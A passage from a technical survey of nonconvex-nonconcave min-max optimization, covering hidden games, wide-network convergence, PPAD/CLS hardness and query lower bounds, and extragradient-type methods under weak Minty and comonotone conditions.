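Flokas and colleagues prove that the motion is periodic from "safe" starting points, meaning those from which the players can move along their curves until P reaches p and Q reaches its counterpart, q. From a safe start, the long-run averages of the outputs P and Q converge to p and q, and the average payoff converges to the value of the hidden game. Averaging a network's parameters instead generally gives a different result, so a practical version would keep many snapshots from the run and choose one at random.

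With more than two strategies, the motion need not be periodic. If separate parameters control each strategy's weight, the flow still has a conserved quantity, and it preserves volume after a change of variables. When the outputs are logistic functions, the flow is Poincaré recurrent, meaning that almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Separate parameters are a strong assumption, since an ordinary network shares parameters across its outputs.

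Starts that are not safe can lead to convergence, but to the wrong place. Flokas and colleagues construct hidden games in which a positive share of starting points leads to false equilibria, which are stationary in the parameters but are not equilibria of the hidden game. Suppose, for instance, that p = q = ½ and v = 4, that P has a local maximum with value 0.7 and that Q has one with value 0.3. At the corresponding parameters

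f_xx = 4P″·(0.3 − 0.5) > 0, f_yy = 4Q″·(0.7 − 0.5) < 0, f_xy = 0.

This is a strict local Nash point, so it satisfies the local minimax definition and attracts GDA at every timescale ratio. Its payoff is −0.16, while the value of the hidden game is 0. The max-player would gain by raising Q, but its function has a local peak at 0.3 and gradient ascent cannot get past it. No local definition or stability test could detect this. The problem comes from how the parameters produce the outputs, and also occurs when a single network is trained to a poor local optimum.

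### Do large networks cycle?

Dimension alone gives no protection. If f(x, y) has an attracting cycle, then

f(x, y) + ½(u₁² + … + u_k²) − ½(w₁² + … + w_k²)

has one too, where the min-player also controls u and the max-player w. The extra variables tend to zero and the rest of the game is unchanged. But this says nothing about the games that arise from actual networks and data. Both Hsieh and colleagues and Letcher leave it open whether such cycles occur in GANs, and Hsieh and colleagues caution that their examples are not meant to identify the main cause of failed GAN training.

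A result from 2025 gives conditions under which wide networks do converge. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, start from the observation that simple gradient methods often converge in practice on problems that are not convex-concave. They consider two players, each with a network that has one hidden layer, and an objective of the form

I₁(F) + I₂(F, G) − I₃(G),

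where F and G are the networks' outputs. The interaction I₂ is bilinear, as in the games of Flokas and colleagues, but I₁ and I₃ are strongly convex. These private terms pull each player's output towards a definite value, which removes the conserved quantity that keeps a hidden bilinear game circling.

The pull acts on the players' outputs, so it has to carry over to their parameters. It does as long as the smallest singular value of each network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its parameters, stays away from zero. If it reached zero, some changes in the outputs would be impossible. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that random Gaussian initialization makes the Jacobians well conditioned at the start with high probability. They then bound the total distance that alternating GDA can travel. If the networks are wide enough, the iterates stay in the region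 where the Jacobians are well conditioned and converge to a saddle point at a geometric rate.

The required width is of order μ²n³/d, up to constants and logarithms, where n is the number of training samples, d the input dimension and μ the strong convexity constant. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, n³/d is about 4 × 10¹⁰, so the theorem would require billions of hidden units unless μ is very small. The max-player's step is also 18L²/μ_y² times the min-player's, where L is the smoothness constant and μ_y measures how strongly the size of the max-player's gradient bounds its shortfall from its best value. If L/μ_y is 100, the ratio is 180,000.

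Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis acknowledge that their setting still differs from practice, where networks are usually deep, with layers of fixed width, and training often takes several inner steps for each outer one. The strongly convex terms are a further restriction because the original GAN objective lacks them. The theorem therefore explains how a class of neural games can avoid cycles, but it does not establish that the networks used in practice belong to that class.

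Stable training and good samples, as in the GAN experiments of Huang and colleagues, do not show whether the parameters approached a stationary point or kept moving around a cycle on which every generator was good. Telling these apart would require tracking the gradient norm over the full dataset late in training, since the gradient on a small random batch stays above zero in either case. In the almost bilinear game, the gradient norm levels off near 1.155 instead of falling towards zero.

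## How hard it is for any algorithm to find a stationary point

A game that traps gradient descent ascent in a cycle can still be easy for another algorithm. In the forsaken-solution game of the previous section, computing the gradient at every point of a grid with spacing 0.01 on the square [−2, 2]² takes 160,801 evaluations, and at the grid point (0.08, 0.41) the gradient norm is only 0.0016. Certain update rules cycle around the stationary point even though this simple search locates it approximately.

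Grid search is impractical with many variables. With ten variables per player, a grid with the same range and spacing has about 10⁵² points. Minimization avoids this growth because gradient descent needs on the order of 1/ε² steps in any dimension. Results from 2026 prove that no comparable algorithm exists for min-max problems on a box if it has to work for every smooth f.

### Query bounds and complexity classes

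A query lower bound applies to algorithms that learn about f only by choosing points and receiving the values of f and ∇f there. It is a bound on the number of queries, however much the algorithm computes between them, so it doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. A complexity-class result concerns the running time of algorithms that are given a full description of f, such as a formula or a program. It is conditional, because it shows only that a fast algorithm could also be used to solve other problems quickly that researchers believe to be hard.

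Neither result implies the other. If a game is defined by a modest table of numbers, an algorithm can read the whole table, so there is no large query bound. Computing an equilibrium from the table may still take a very long time.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, for the same reason that a finite path with a beginning has an end. Its defining problem, End-of-a-Line, is set in a directed graph with up to 2ⁿ nodes, each with at most one edge in and one edge out. Short programs compute the neighbours of any node. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end, and following the path may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete.

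CLS (continuous local search) is a smaller class. In its version of the path problem, each node also has a number that rises along every path and so measures progress. Finding a stationary point when minimizing on a box is in CLS. This problem is easy when 1/ε is polynomial in the dimension, and CLS-hard when ε is exponentially small.

### Existence on a compact convex domain

Suppose that x ranges over a compact convex set X and y over another such set Y. Define the map

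P(z) = Π(z + V(z)),

where Π moves a point to the nearest feasible one. P is one step of projected GDA with step size 1. It is continuous and maps the domain into itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point. At a fixed point neither player has a feasible first-order improvement, so every smooth f has a stationary point on such a domain. The theorem gives no method for finding it.

Most of the results below call (x, y) ε-stationary if

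−∇x f(x, y)·(x′ − x) ≤ ε and ∇y f(x, y)·(y′ − y) ≤ ε

for all feasible x′ and y′. Some papers apply the condition to each coordinate separately, or use the distance ‖z − P(z)‖ instead. Converting between these measures changes ε only by polynomial factors or powers.

A small gradient norm is a different requirement from stationarity, and a box may contain no point that meets it. For example, f(x, y) = x has gradient norm 1 everywhere, but every point with x = 0 is stationary on [0, 1]². *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that deciding whether a box contains a point with small gradient norm is NP-hard, even for a fixed tolerance of 1/24.

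### Approximate local solutions

That paper's main results concern (ε, δ)-local min-max points. At such a point, the min-player cannot lower f by ε or more by moving a distance of at most δ, and the max-player cannot raise f by ε or more by moving at most δ. Despite the name, this is an approximate local Nash point, because each player moves while the other stays fixed.

How hard these points are to find depends on δ. In the table, G is a Lipschitz constant of f, L is its smoothness constant, d is the dimension, and |f| is at most B.

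| Size of δ | Minimization | Min-max |
|---|---|---|
| δ < ε/G | every point qualifies | every point qualifies |
| √(ε/L) ≤ δ < √(2ε/L) | order BL/ε gradient steps | a solution always exists; PPAD-complete |
| δ ≥ √d, the whole domain | NP-hard | a solution may not exist; NP-hard |

The function (x − y)² on [0, 1]² illustrates the table. Its stationary points are those with x = y. There the max-player can gain at most δ² by moving a distance δ, so these points qualify when δ² < ε. If δ = 1, then from any point the min-player can reach 0 and the max-player can reach at least 1/4, so no point qualifies for ε below 1/8.

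In the middle row, every stationary point qualifies, because smoothness limits the gain from a short move to Lδ²/2 < ε. Even the origin of −x² + y² qualifies, although each player makes its worst choice there. The hardness therefore lies in finding any stationary point at all, not in telling good ones from bad ones.

Daskalakis and colleagues also prove that, in this middle range, the number of queries must grow exponentially in at least one of 1/ε, L, G and d. They explain the contrast with minimization by considering paths on which one player or the other improves at each step. In minimization, every step lowers f, so if f is bounded, a path of substantial steps must be short, and the value at a point indicates how far along the path it is. In a min-max problem, steps in x lower f but steps in y raise it, so a very long path can keep repeating the same few values, and an algorithm that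 lands on it gets no indication of where it ends.

### The role of joint constraints

These hardness proofs need constraints that link x and y, such as a requirement that x and y stay close. GANs and adversarial training have no such constraints. In adversarial training, for example, the permitted attacks do not depend on the classifier's weights.

A simpler proof by Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, makes the role of the link easy to see. It starts from a linear variational inequality, which asks for a point z in a box such that

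F(z)·(z′ − z) ≥ 0 for all z′ in the box, where F(z) = Dz + c.

This problem is PPAD-hard for a general matrix D. The proof embeds it in the objective f(x, y) = (x − y)·F(x), whose partial gradients are

∇x f = F(x) + Dᵀ(x − y) and ∇y f = −F(x).

If the constraints keep x and y close, the term with x − y is negligible and both players improve their objectives by moving in the direction −F(x). The constraint can block the player who is farther along in that direction, but not the one behind. So at a stationary point neither player can improve by moving, and x approximately solves the variational inequality.

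The argument fails without the constraint that keeps x and y close. For example, the variational inequality for F(z) = ½ − z on [0, 1] has the solutions 0, ½ and 1. For f = (x − y)(½ − x) on the full square, (0.75, 1) is stationary because ∇x f is zero there and the max-player is already at its upper limit, but 0.75 does not solve the variational inequality. Requiring |x − y| ≤ 0.05 excludes this point, and when x and y are both near 0.75, both players gain by moving up.

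The objective is also linear in y, and such nonconvex-concave problems need only polynomially many queries in d and 1/ε when x and y have separate domains, so the difficulty comes entirely from the joint constraint. Bernasconi and colleagues go further and give each player a separate constraint that depends on the other player's choice. These constraints can force y to equal x, which makes the problem PPAD-hard even for bilinear objectives.

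### Separate constraints and the problem of imitation

Many hardness proofs for ordinary games use imitation. One player chooses x and is rewarded for matching F(y), and the other chooses y and is rewarded for matching x, so any equilibrium gives a fixed point of F. This is impossible in min-max problems, where the payoffs are opposed, so if one player gains by moving closer, the other gains by moving away. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) gets around this obstacle and proves PPAD-hardness on the hypercube, where each variable ranges over [0, 1] independently.

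The proof encodes a problem called PureCircuit. The task is to assign 0, 1 or "undetermined" to every node of a circuit, which may contain loops, so that every gate's rule is satisfied. A NOR gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 0, and 0 if either is 1. A PURIFY gate copies an input of 0 or 1 to both of its outputs. If the input is undetermined, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

Each node q has a block of variables for each player. A large distance between the two blocks stands for the value 1 and a small distance for 0. The objective is

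f = Σ_q s_q H_q + Σ_q Σ_i M_i ‖x_i^q − y_i^q‖².

The signal s_q is the value that q's gate should produce, computed smoothly from the distances at the gate's inputs. H_q depends only on q's own variables and is meant to push the players apart when s_q is 1.

The variables at node q also feed later gates, so both players have a reason to distort them. This interference acts on the partial gradients at q like an extra term Δ_q‖x^q − y^q‖², whose coefficient Δ_q is not known in advance. The construction therefore makes n copies of the variables at each node and gives copy i its own coefficient M_i as a guess for −Δ_q. The M_i are evenly spaced over a range of positive and negative values.

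Where the guess is wrong, a term c(x_i − y_i)² remains, with c = M_i + Δ_q far from zero. One player moves toward the other, who moves away in the same direction until it reaches the edge of the box and the first player catches up. Similarly, all the stationary points of (x − y)² on the square have x = y. These copies contribute distances of order 1/|c|, which add up like a harmonic series to order log n, and the interference Δ_q grows equally slowly. The guesses cover a range that grows faster than log n, so in some copies the guess nearly cancels the interference.

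On those copies H_q has to keep the players apart, but it can't always succeed. By Brouwer's theorem, if H_q is zero whenever x = y, some equilibrium must have x = y. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore make such equilibria hard to find by building H_q from the linear variational inequality. If the players come together when the signal is 1, their common position solves the inequality. If they never do, the distances between them give a valid assignment for the circuit. Both hard problems encode the same End-of-a-Line instance, so every stationary point gives a solution to that instance.

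The theorem holds when 1/ε is polynomial in d. It rules out any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε, unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. Daskalakis and colleagues had already shown that the problem is in PPAD, so it is PPAD-complete.

### An exponential number of queries

The algorithm sees the whole PureCircuit instance, so that proof gives no query bound. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves one by adding oracle gates. An oracle gate has N inputs and contains a hidden function 𝓛 from N bits to one bit. If all the inputs are definite, the output must equal 𝓛 of the inputs; otherwise it can be anything. For a circuit with m nodes, finding a valid assignment takes at least 2^(Cm^(1/3)) calls to 𝓛, for some constant C > 0. The bound is based on a 1989 result of Hirsch, Papadimitriou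 and Vavasis on Brouwer fixed points.

This bound transfers to f only if each query to f or ∇f can be answered with a few calls to 𝓛. The proof therefore extends 𝓛 smoothly from the corners of the cube [0, 1]^N to its interior, so that the extension at any point depends on at most one corner. An algorithm that found a stationary point with few queries would then solve the circuit with few calls, which is impossible. The proof also replaces the linear variational inequality with a smooth function whose fixed points are hard to find, because an algorithm could learn the inequality's matrix with polynomially many queries.

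There are a polynomial p and a constant c > 0 such that, for all large d and every ε ≤ 1/p(d), any algorithm needs at least 2^(d^c) queries to find an ε-stationary point of some function f from [0, 1]^d × [0, 1]^d to [−1, 1], where f and ∇f both have Lipschitz constant 1. The same bound holds if each query also returns higher derivatives up to any fixed order, so second derivatives do not help in the worst case.

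The theorem applies only when ε shrinks as d grows. If d is fixed, grid search takes a number of queries polynomial in 1/ε, though the degree of the polynomial grows with d. Bernasconi and colleagues note that an algorithm with d^(O(1/ε)) queries might exist for fixed ε.

We also learn little from the bound about problems of realistic size. The proof turns a circuit with m nodes into a problem with on the order of m¹² variables per player, which makes c about 1/36. For a billion variables, 2^(d^(1/36)) is only about 3. The construction also uses more than 10⁶⁴ copies of each variable. A more efficient proof might improve these numbers, but for now the theorem settles only the asymptotic question.

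Both 2026 theorems depend on the boundary of the box. As the first section explained, gradient descent in both variables finds ε-stationary points of any smooth f that is bounded below on the whole space, but it can fail on a box. The hardness results therefore do not apply to unconstrained problems with bounded f.

### Quadratic objectives

The functions in these proofs are complicated, but the problem is also hard for simple ones. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, prove PPAD-hardness for quadratic polynomials on the hypercube, again with 1/ε polynomial in d. This holds even if the polynomials have no squared variables and each variable appears in at most three terms. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, independently prove PPAD-completeness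 for quadratic objectives in work from the same month. Linear objectives are easy, so hardness cannot extend to a lower degree.

Bernasconi and colleagues first replace the smooth circuit signals by a polynomial of degree three. For a NOR gate with inputs u and v, let D_u and D_v be the squared distances at the two input nodes. The min-player controls three further variables a_u, a_v and b in [0, 1], and f contains

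a_u(3m − D_u) + a_v(3m − D_v) + δb(a_u + a_v − ½) + δ²bH,

where m is now the dimension of the variational inequality, H is the term for the output node, and δ is very small. The first two terms dominate, so a_u goes to 1 if D_u is clearly above 3m and to 0 if it is clearly below, and likewise for a_v. The coefficient of b is then about −δ/2 if both inputs are 0 and at least δ/2 otherwise. So b goes to 1 exactly when both inputs are 0, which is the NOR rule. For this to work, δ²H must stay well below δ/2, and much of the proof consists of showing that H does not grow with the number of copies.

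There is no simple exact way to reduce the degree from three to two, because a quadratic polynomial with rational coefficients always has a rational stationary point, while for some cubic ones every stationary point is irrational. Both papers therefore write a product of three variables as a combination of cubes and approximate each cube. Anagnostides and colleagues do this with tangent lines. The tangent to x³ at p is 3p²x − 2p³, and on [0, 1] the highest of many such tangents is close to x³. Each tangent is multiplied by an auxiliary weight ζ_p, and the weights add up to 1. The weighted sum is quadratic in x and the weights together, and a player who wants it to be large puts nearly all the weight on the highest tangent. The slope of that tangent, 3p², is close to 3x², the slope of x³, so the incentives for the other variables stay almost the same.

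Quadratic objectives without squared terms also describe games between two teams whose members share a payoff but choose independently. With one player on each team, linear programming finds an equilibrium. If only one team has a single player, finding an equilibrium is CLS-complete when ε is exponentially small. With two players on each team, it is PPAD-complete even at the much coarser precision of inverse-polynomial ε.

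### One variable per player

With one variable per player, grid search takes order 1/ε² queries, so dimension is no obstacle. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) shows that any deterministic algorithm needs at least order ε^(−1/2) queries to reach ‖z − P(z)‖ < ε on [0, 1]² with a fixed smoothness constant. This rules out a deterministic method as fast as bisection, which finds a root of a function of one variable in order log(1/ε) steps.

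Their hard functions are first defined on a larger square, [0, N]², and contain a path that runs only right and up from the lower left corner. The only approximate fixed point is at the end of the path, so the algorithm has to discover the path piece by piece, which takes order N queries at accuracy 0.01. Shrinking the square to [0, 1]² and dividing f by N³ keeps the smoothness constant at 100 and changes the accuracy to 0.01/N². For ε = 10⁻⁸, N is 1,000. If ε instead measures the gap in the earlier inequalities, the same functions give a bound of order ε^(−1/3) queries.

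The problem is also CLS-hard when the algorithm has a full description of f. The proof places the nodes of the path problem along the diagonal of the square in order of their potential, so that every edge leads right and then up. The input specifies ε by its digits, so the result rules out running times polynomial in log(1/ε), unless every CLS problem can be solved in polynomial time. Grid search is consistent with this, because each additional decimal digit of accuracy multiplies its running time by about 100. This construction does not show whether the two-variable problem is also PPAD-hard, because the paths it encodes always have a potential.

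### A path that always reaches a solution

Guaranteed convergence is still possible despite these results. *STay-ON-the-Ridge* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that starts from a fixed corner of a box and reaches a stationary point on the box, under three nondegeneracy assumptions. The method uses second derivatives and handles the coordinates one at a time. A coordinate is satisfied if its component of V is zero, or if the coordinate is already at a wall of the box and that component points outward.

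In stage i, the method keeps the first i − 1 coordinates satisfied and moves along the curve defined by these conditions until coordinate i is satisfied too. If it hits a wall first, it changes the set of conditions and may return to an earlier coordinate. If a coordinate at a wall is about to become unsatisfied, the method releases it from the wall and then keeps its component of V at zero.

The game f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y² on [−1, 1]² shows these moves. Here V = (2x − 5y, 5x − 2y), and GDA with τ = 1 moves away from the solution at the origin. STay-ON-the-Ridge proceeds as follows:

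- From (−1, −1) it raises x. The first component of V stays positive, so x is satisfied only at the wall, at (1, −1).
- It then raises y with x = 1. At (1, 0.4) the first component reaches zero, and x would become unsatisfied if y rose further.
- It now follows the line 2x = 5y downwards, along which x remains satisfied, until the second component is also zero. This happens at the origin.

No quantity improves steadily along such a route, and the number of satisfied coordinates can fall. The proof of convergence instead uses a counting argument. A stage can begin at only finitely many points, each of which has at most one successor and at most one predecessor, and the starting corner has no predecessor. The route therefore cannot revisit a point, so it must end, and it can end only at a stationary point.

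This is the argument that defines PPAD, with the stages as nodes on a path that the method follows. The method can be guaranteed to converge even though the problem is hard, because the path may be exponentially long. The theorem gives a finite bound on the running time that depends on the dimension, the smoothness constants and the degree of nondegeneracy, but it does not show that this bound is polynomial.

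STay-ON-the-Ridge can also stop at a poor point. On (x − y)² over [0, 1]², it stops at its starting corner, where y is the max-player's worst reply to x. In two planar examples that Daskalakis and colleagues tested, GDA and extragradient either ended on a cycle or converged only from nearby starts, while STay-ON-the-Ridge reached the solution from the corner (−1, −1) in both. Grid search would also solve both examples, so they do not show how the length of the path grows with the number of variables.

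## Convergence rates under conditions on the gradient field

No algorithm can find stationary points quickly for every smooth f on a box, but simple gradient methods can do so in any number of dimensions if the gradient field never points too strongly away from one particular point z*. The conditions are inequalities on F = −V = (∇x f, −∇y f), which has Lipschitz constant L.

### The Minty, weak Minty and comonotone conditions

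The Minty condition requires a point z* such that

⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0 for all z.

Along the mean dynamics, the squared distance to z* changes at the rate −2⟨F(z), z − z*⟩, so under this condition it never grows. Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan (2020), in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*, introduced a weaker version, the weak Minty condition:

⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ −ρ‖F(z)‖² for all z.

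The flow may now move away from z*, but only at a rate that the gradient norm limits. Negative comonotonicity, or cohypomonotonicity, asks for the same inequality between every pair of points:

⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ −ρ‖F(z) − F(z′)‖² for all z and z′.

When ρ = 0, this is monotonicity, which for smooth f means that f is convex-concave. Some papers write ρ/2 in place of ρ, and others reverse its sign. All ranges below are for the inequalities as written here.

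The Minty condition implies the weak Minty condition. So does comonotonicity if f has a stationary point, because one can take that point as z′. Neither of the two stronger conditions implies the other:

- f = log(1 + x²) − log(1 + y²) satisfies the Minty condition at the origin. It is not comonotone for any ρ. Just beyond x = 1, ∇x f decreases with an arbitrarily small slope −s, and the inequality would require ρ ≥ 1/s.
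- f = −(c/2)x² + bxy + (c/2)y², with c > 0 and b ≠ 0, has ⟨F(z), z⟩ = −c‖z‖² and ‖F(z)‖² = (b² + c²)‖z‖². It is comonotone with ρ = c/(b² + c²) but violates the Minty condition.

The quadratic example also shows that the weak Minty condition can hold even when the origin is each player's worst point given the other's choice and the flow spirals outward from it.

### EG+ and its rate

The method that Diakonikolas and colleagues propose, EG+, is extragradient with a shorter second step:

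ẑ = z_k − ηF(z_k), z_{k+1} = z_k − αηF(ẑ), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

They use η = 1/L and α = 1/2. The rate follows from expanding the squared distance to z*:

‖z_{k+1} − z*‖² = ‖z_k − z*‖² − 2αη⟨F(ẑ), z_k − z*⟩ + α²η²‖F(ẑ)‖².

Since z_k = ẑ + ηF(z_k), the inner product splits into two parts. The weak Minty condition at ẑ bounds the first:

⟨F(ẑ), ẑ − z*⟩ ≥ −ρ‖F(ẑ)‖².

The second is η⟨F(ẑ), F(z_k)⟩. If η ≤ 1/L, the difference F(ẑ) − F(z_k) has norm at most Lη‖F(z_k)‖ ≤ ‖F(z_k)‖, so

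2⟨F(ẑ), F(z_k)⟩ = ‖F(ẑ)‖² + ‖F(z_k)‖² − ‖F(ẑ) − F(z_k)‖² ≥ ‖F(ẑ)‖².

Together these give

‖z_{k+1} − z*‖² ≤ ‖z_k − z*‖² − αη[(1 − α)η − 2ρ]‖F(ẑ)‖².

If the bracket is positive, every step brings the iterate closer to z* by an amount that depends on the gradient norm. Let D be the initial distance to z*. Summing over T steps, the smallest gradient norm among the trial points satisfies

min ‖F(ẑ)‖² ≤ D² / (T αη[(1 − α)η − 2ρ]).

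The smallest gradient norm over T iterations therefore falls as 1/√T, so on the order of 1/ε² iterations are enough to reach a norm of ε. For ρ = 0, η = 1/L and α = 1/2, the bound is 2LD/√T. With L = D = 1 and ε = 0.01, this guarantees the required accuracy within 40,000 iterations, each with two gradient evaluations. Gradient descent on a function with L = Δ = 1 needs at most 20,000 steps for the same accuracy.

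The bracket is positive when ρ < (1 − α)η/2, which is 1/(4L) for these step sizes. The original proof bounds the cross terms less tightly, so it requires ρ < 1/(8L). In both versions, the guarantee applies to the best trial point so far, which may not be the last one.

As Diakonikolas and colleagues observe, the proof uses the inequality only near z*. The iterates never move farther from z* than their initial distance D, and the trial points stay within 2D of it. The weak Minty condition and the Lipschitz bound therefore only have to hold on a ball of radius 2D around z*.

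### The almost bilinear game again

The game f = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), whose cycle traps gradient methods with vanishing steps, satisfies the weak Minty condition. (In this game ε is a parameter, not the target accuracy.) Its operator is F(z) = (y, −x − ε(y − y³)), so

⟨F(z), z⟩ = −ε(y² − y⁴) ≥ −εy² ≥ −ε‖F(z)‖².

The condition holds at the origin with ρ = ε. No smaller ρ works, because both inequalities become nearly tight at points where x = −ε(y − y³) and y is small.

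The cubic term in F makes its slope unbounded, so F has no Lipschitz constant on the whole plane, but it does have one on a ball. Suppose ε = 0.1 and EG+ starts at the radius of the cycle, r² = 4/3. On the ball of twice that radius, L = 2, so ρ = 0.1 is below 1/(4L) = 0.125. EG+ with η = α = 1/2 must then reach points with arbitrarily small gradient. The original range, which stops at 1/(8L) = 0.0625, would not cover this start.

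The bound is very loose here. It allows about 1.07 million iterations before the gradient norm reaches 0.01, whereas each iteration close to the origin reduces the distance to it by about 7%.

This result is consistent with the theorem of Hsieh and colleagues, by which extragradient converges to the cycle, because the two cover different step sizes. To leading order, as in the earlier section on cycles, extragradient with equal fixed steps η settles near r² = (4/3)(1 − η/ε) if η is below ε, and spirals into the origin if η exceeds ε. With ε = 0.1, a step of 0.2 shrinks r² by about 2% per iteration near the origin. Vanishing steps eventually fall below ε, and from then on the cycle attracts nearby iterates. The rate theorem excludes vanishing steps because it requires a trial step that stays above 2ρ.

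The theorem's condition is stricter than this game requires. By the same calculation, EG+ is attracted to the origin when (2 − α)η > ε, whereas the theorem requires (1 − α)η > 2ε. With equal steps, α = 1, the theorem covers no positive ρ. Its condition must account for the worst outward push in any direction, but in this game the push averaged over a turn is half of the worst one.

The origin is stationary, but it is not a local minimax point, and the game has none. With EG+, the gradient norm tends to zero at the origin instead of leveling off, which removes the visible sign of failure. A stopping rule based on the gradient would therefore not detect that the run has failed to solve the sequential game.

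### How large can ρ be?

Pethick and colleagues explain the range of ρ geometrically. At a trial point ẑ, the weak Minty condition confines z* to the half-space of points w with

⟨F(ẑ), ẑ − w⟩ ≥ −ρ‖F(ẑ)‖².

If η > 2ρ and η ≤ 1/L, the current iterate lies outside this half-space, so projecting onto it brings the iterate closer to z*. The projection is a step along −F(ẑ) of length

η⟨F(ẑ), F(z_k)⟩/‖F(ẑ)‖² − ρ

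times ‖F(ẑ)‖. It needs only the two gradients that EG+ already computes, so choosing α afresh at each iteration costs nothing extra. The factor is at least η/2 − ρ, which gives convergence for every ρ < 1/(2L), again with order 1/ε² iterations.

For a fixed α, Pethick and colleagues prove a matching limit. If η = 1/L and ρ ≥ (1 − α)/(2L), there is a problem on which EG+ does not converge. The quadratic above already has this property. Take b² + c² = 1, so that L = 1 and ρ = c. One EG+ step with η = 1 multiplies the squared distance by

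1 + 2α(1 + c)(2c − 1 + α),

which is below 1 exactly when α < 1 − 2c. As c approaches 1/2, the second step has to become vanishingly short.

Their method also handles constraints. The trial step ends with a projection onto the feasible set, and the second step includes a correction for that projection. In the weak Minty condition, F(z) + n replaces F(z), where n is any outward normal vector to the feasible set at z (n = 0 in the interior). The smallest norm of F(z) + n over all such n then measures stationarity, and it is at least as strict as the distance ‖z − P(z)‖ from the previous section. This theorem applies to the game with a global Nash point behind a repelling cycle, where ρ is below 1/(2L). With suitable fixed trial steps, the method reaches a stationary point from every starting point.

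In the forsaken-solution game, ρ is too large for a step of 1/L. This step is set by the highest curvature anywhere, so a longer step is safe where the curvature is lower. The curvature-based variant starts a line search just below 1/‖J(z_k)‖, which requires one eigenvalue computation. It converges as long as its trial steps stay above 2ρ.

Böhm (2023), in *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions*, modifies the optimistic method in the same spirit:

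z_{k+1} = z_k − η[(1 + α)F(z_k) − F(z_{k−1})].

With α = 1 this is the usual optimistic method. The modified version converges if η > 2ρ and ηL ≤ (1 − α)/(1 + α), so a small enough α again covers every ρ < 1/(2L). Each iteration takes one new gradient instead of two, but for ρ = 1/(8L) and the best α, the bound on total gradient evaluations is still higher, roughly 18L²D²/ε² against 14L²D²/ε² for EG+.

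The factor of 2 in ρ < 1/(2L) comes from the trial point, which only approximates a proximal point. Suppose that a method could find the exact proximal point w, which satisfies w + ηF(w) = z. Then ⟨F(w), z − w⟩ equals η‖F(w)‖², where EG+ guarantees only half as much. The step

z ← z − (η − ρ)F(w)

therefore lowers the squared distance to z* by at least (η − ρ)²‖F(w)‖², and the condition on ρ becomes ρ < η.

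*Revisiting Inexact Fixed-Point Iterations for Min-Max Problems* (Alacaoglu, Kim and Wright, 2024) turns this into an algorithm for every ρ < 1/L. When η < 1/L, the equation for w corresponds to a strongly convex-strongly concave problem, even though f is neither convex nor concave, so an inner loop can solve it in a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy. The algorithm needs more computation as ρ approaches 1/L, because η has to lie between the two. The number of outer steps grows as η approaches ρ, and the inner loops take longer as η approaches 1/L.

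The solution of −x² + 5xy − y² falls in the new part of the range, since ⟨F(z), z⟩ = −2x² + 2y², the smallest possible ρ is 2/21, and L is 7, which gives ρ = 0.67/L. Fan, Li and Chen (2024), in *Weaker MVI Condition*, had reached about 0.63/L with several exploration steps per iteration, slightly too small to cover this example. They conjectured that first-order methods cannot go beyond 1/L. At exactly 1/L, the condition allows f = −(L/2)x² + (L/2)y², where the players don't interact and V points straight away from the only stationary point.

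### Faster rates under comonotonicity

Under comonotonicity the relaxed proximal step T(z) = z − (η − ρ)F(w) has a stronger property. It never increases the distance between any two points, and not only the distance to z*. Halpern's iteration, a classical scheme for such maps, pulls each iterate back towards the starting point:

z_{k+1} = z_0/(k + 2) + (k + 1)T(z_k)/(k + 2).

The effect is clearest when T is a rotation of the plane about the origin. If T were applied repeatedly without the anchor, the iterate would circle the origin forever. With the anchor at z_0, the iterate z_k is the average of z_0, T(z_0), …, T^k(z_0), and its distance from the origin falls like 1/k. In general, the error after k iterations falls like 1/k, so reaching error ε takes on the order of 1/ε iterations instead of 1/ε².

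Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Constrained Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization and Comonotone Inclusion*, obtain this rate without an inner loop by anchoring extragradient. Their method handles constraints and every ρ < 1/(2L), and the guarantee holds for the last iterate. No first-order method can improve on order 1/T, even for convex-concave f. They also prove that the iterates of their second anchored method, which requires ρ ≤ 1/(20L), converge to a single solution.

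Later convergence results are stronger. *Accelerated Extragradient-Type Methods* (2025) combines extragradient with Nesterov's momentum. It proves that, under comonotonicity, the last iterate's error falls asymptotically faster than 1/k and the iterates converge. *Accelerated Convergence of a Second-Order Dynamical System* (2026) derives accelerated algorithms for comonotone problems from a differential equation with an acceleration term.

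The almost bilinear game is also comonotone, again with ρ = ε, because y³ increases with y. These methods can reach the game's origin at the faster rate on a bounded region where the Lipschitz condition holds. According to Böhm, it is an open question whether any method achieves 1/T under the weak Minty condition alone.

### Noisy gradients

The usual remedy for noise in gradients computed from random batches of data is to shrink all step sizes, but here the trial step has to stay above 2ρ. If it stays fixed, the trial point remains noisy. When F is nonlinear, the average of F over noisy trial points then differs from F at the exact trial point, which creates a bias that doesn't vanish.

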